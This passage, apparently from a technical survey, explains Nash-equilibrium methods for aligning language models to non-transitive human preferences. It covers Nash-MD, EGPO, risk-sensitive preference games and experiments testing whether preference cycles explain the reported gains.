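An even mix of the three responses wins half of its comparisons against each of A, B and C. Any other mix loses to at least one of the three. For example, a policy that always writes A loses two thirds of its comparisons with one that always writes C.

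In Table 2, the win rate against an opponent that always writes A is

0.5a + 0.4b + 0.4c = 0.4 + 0.1a

This reaches 1/2 only when a is 1, so the Nash policy always writes A. The same argument applies whenever one response beats every other by majority (a Condorcet winner). Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* that this solution is known in social choice theory as a *maximal lottery* and puts all its probability on a Condorcet winner if there is one.

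The preference model therefore keeps much more information than the policy does. A perfect model records every win probability in Table 2, but the Nash policy would be the same whether A won 51% or 99% of its comparisons, and it wouldn't change if C beat B. In the population of Table 8, the 40% of judges who rank A last would get A every time. The even mix for Table 1 gives each group its favorite a third of the time, but only by chance, because the policy's input doesn't identify who is asking.

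When the majorities form a cycle, their strengths do affect the policy. With three responses, each one's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. If C's win rate over A in Table 1 rose from 67% to 90%, B's share would rise from 33% to 55%, and A and C would fall to 23% each, even though B's win rates against A and C had not changed.

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy reflects diverse preferences better than a policy that maximizes a reward. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size each have one strict preference and are otherwise indifferent, and the three preferences form a cycle like the one in Table 1. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the Nash policy produces the three responses in the same proportions. Maximizing the fitted score without a penalty produces a single response, and a slight shift in the groups' sizes can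 change which one.

The Nash policy can change just as suddenly when the majorities don't form a cycle. If A's win rate over B in Table 2 fell from 51% to 49%, B would become the Condorcet winner, and the policy would switch from always writing A to always writing B. The preference model's accuracy therefore matters most near such a tie.

A policy can also win more comparisons than another while scoring lower on average, even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly. Suppose one policy always writes a response that scores 0, while a second writes a response that scores 1 in 90% of cases and a terrible one that scores −20 in the rest. The second policy wins 66% of comparisons, but its average score is −1.1. Making the terrible response worse would hardly change the policy's win rate. Maximizing either win rate or average score would eliminate the terrible response if the policy could write anything,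 but if it can't avoid occasional failures, maximizing win rate does little to make them less severe.

### The penalty toward a reference model

In practice, each player also pays a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The first player's payoff becomes

P(first policy wins) − τ × (first policy's divergence) + τ × (second policy's divergence)

where τ is the penalty strength. The penalized game has exactly one Nash policy, which satisfies

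π(A) proportional to π_ref(A) × e^(w(A)/τ)

This is the formula for IPO's ideal policy, except that w(A) is now A's average chance of beating the policy's own responses. The policy therefore appears on both sides of the formula, and training has to find a policy that satisfies it.

**Table 16: Nash policies when the reference model writes A, B and C equally often**

| Preferences | Penalty strength | A | B | C |
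|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | any, or none | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Table 2 | 1 | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| Table 2 | 0.1 | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| Table 2 | none | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a penalty strength of 0.1, IPO favors B instead (Table 13). The difference comes entirely from the opponent. The reference model often writes C, which B beats easily, but the Nash policy rarely writes C, so B loses that advantage.

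### Finding the Nash policy

One way to play this game is to repeatedly replace the current policy with the best reply to it. In Table 1, this never converges, because the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. The average of all these policies approaches the even mix, but using it would mean storing every past version of a large language model. Researchers therefore want methods in which the latest policy itself approaches the Nash policy.

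Munos and colleagues' method, *Nash-MD*, repeats three steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference model by taking a weighted average of their log-probabilities. This mixture is the opponent.
2. Calculate each response's average probability of beating the opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability for each response by e^(η × that average), where η is the step size, and rescale the results to sum to one. This is the new policy.

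After T rounds with suitable step sizes, the KL divergence between the Nash policy and the current one is provably at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) nats. With a penalty strength τ of 0.1, the bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 nats after about 80,000 rounds.

A language model has too many possible responses for these steps, so the practical version uses samples. The policy generates one response and the opponent generates another. The reward is the preference model's prediction minus the penalty. In *self-play*, the opponent is the current policy.

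Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, improve the guarantee by using two updates per round. The first is a trial step against the current policy. The second starts from the same point as the first but is taken against the trial policy, which dampens the circling. The guaranteed bound on the divergence shrinks by a constant factor each round. With three responses and a penalty strength of 0.1, it halves about every 49 rounds. For Table 2, starting from an even mix, the bound falls below 0.01 nats after about 230 rounds, or about 460 updates.

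However, the theorem requires a step size that shrinks as the number of possible responses grows. With a million responses, each halving would take about 14 million rounds, and a language model can write far more than that many responses. The guarantee therefore does little to explain why EGPO works on language models.

Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy, using another Gemma model in place of human judges. The best EGPO policy beat the reference model in 77.4% of comparisons, against 72.9% for Nash-MD. In direct comparisons, EGPO won between 53% and 56% of the time. The same model judged responses in both training and testing, so the results measure how well each algorithm matched that model's preferences, including any errors in them.

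They also report that the judge behaved non-transitively. A third method, MPO, did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference model but beat Nash-MD directly. The majorities still rank MPO first, Nash-MD second and the reference model third, so there is no cycle. The cycle sum is about 0.19 for one set of checkpoints, compared with 2.2 for Table 2. These results are also averages over many prompts, and averaging can create or hide an inconsistency.

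### Preferences for the worst cases

In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) object that Nash methods optimize an average. A response that divides people can have the same win rate as one that nearly everyone finds acceptable, and a policy that is usually good but sometimes disastrous can match one that is reliably decent. Their *risk-sensitive preference games* replace the average over the opponent's responses with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes.

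They trained policies on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for both helpfulness and harm. A response counted as a win only if a judge model preferred it and a safety model rated it safer. On the worst 12.5% of randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive policy won 37.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the same method without risk sensitivity. The test used 100 prompts, so the worst 12.5% were only 12 or 13 prompts, and the reported spreads were ±9.5 and ±12.3 points. The same risk setting also beat the method without risk sensitivity on the three other sets of prompts, but most of the other risk settings gave smaller and less consistent gains.

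This version doesn't solve the problem of divided opinion, because each win probability is already an average over judges. In Table 2, A wins at least 50% of the time whatever the opponent writes, while B's win rate can fall to 40%. A cautious player would therefore favor A even more strongly, although many judges rank it last. The framework also allows caution about groups of judges, but developers would then need to know which group made each judgment.

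Horwitz and colleagues also retrained EGPO with their own setup. It won 27.9% of the time on the worst random prompts, almost the same as the simpler method without the look-ahead step (27.1%), and did worse than that method on the other three sets. On this measure, the advantage that Zhou and colleagues found did not appear with a different judge and setup.

### Whether cycles explain the gains

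Nash methods usually differ from ordinary preference training in several ways. They train on fresh responses from the current policy, often use a model that takes both responses as input, and may query a stronger judge. Any of these differences could improve a policy even if the preferences contained no cycles.

In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) adapted a Nash method to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The adapted model's images beat the original model's in 78.5% of comparisons on average, against 74.8% for online DPO. For each prompt, the researchers generated eight images, ranked them with each of five scoring models, and trained on the images with the best and worst average ranks. Each image had a single average rank, so the training signal for a prompt couldn't contain a cycle.

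The gain came instead from changing the penalty for drift. Online DPO penalizes drift from the original model, while the Nash method splits the penalty between drift from the original model and drift from the previous version of the policy. When Hu and colleagues penalized only drift from the original model, their method became online DPO and lost its advantage. The same five scoring models were also used to evaluate the final images, so the gain may partly be a better fit to those scorers.

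Fresh samples help with an ordinary reward model too. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) has the policy generate new responses in each round and trains it to match the differences between their reward scores. Even with single-score rewards, it outperformed DPO at summarizing Reddit posts. General Preference Optimization uses nearly the same loss, with average log-odds in place of the reward. So when a Nash method beats DPO trained on a fixed dataset, the advantage may come from the new responses.

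Munos and colleagues' summarization experiment suggests that the choice of opponent in training matters. The best Nash-MD policy beat a policy trained against the fixed starting model in 84% of comparisons judged by Google's PaLM 2, and both used the same preference model. It also beat the policy from ordinary reward training 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that this second result doesn't show that Nash-MD is better, because the two methods used different learned models and neither was carefully tuned.

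To isolate the effect of cycles, researchers could use a single preference model to train two policies. One policy would learn directly from the model's predictions, and the other from Bradley-Terry scores fitted to those predictions. Fitting the scores removes only the part of the predictions that scores can't express. Both policies would start from the same model, use the same training algorithm and number of fresh samples, and be evaluated by judges that played no part in training, with a correction for length. None of these studies makes this comparison. Zhang and colleagues came closest by using the same training algorithms with both models, but their two models differed in more than the ability to represent cycles.

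An ordinary win rate might miss the benefit even in this experiment. With preferences like those in Table 2 and little or no penalty, the first policy would write A, the second would write B, and the first would win 60% of the time. With preferences like those in Table 1, the Nash policy wins exactly 50% against every opponent, including a policy that always writes A. Its advantage is that no opponent can beat it. To measure that, researchers would have to train a new opponent against each policy and see how badly the policy loses. Beforehand, they should also measure the cyclic remainder in the preference model's predictions. If it is close to zero, the two policies should perform equally well, and any large difference must have another cause.

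Even a perfect preference model only predicts what judges choose, including their oversights. Suppose A contains an error that most readers miss and still wins 52% of comparisons with B. If these are the only two responses, the Nash policy without a penalty always produces A. In Xing's example of limited attention, the Nash policy finds the best response and the Bradley-Terry fit does not, but only because the judges are not biased toward the wrong one. If they had a small bias toward it, the policy would consistently produce it.
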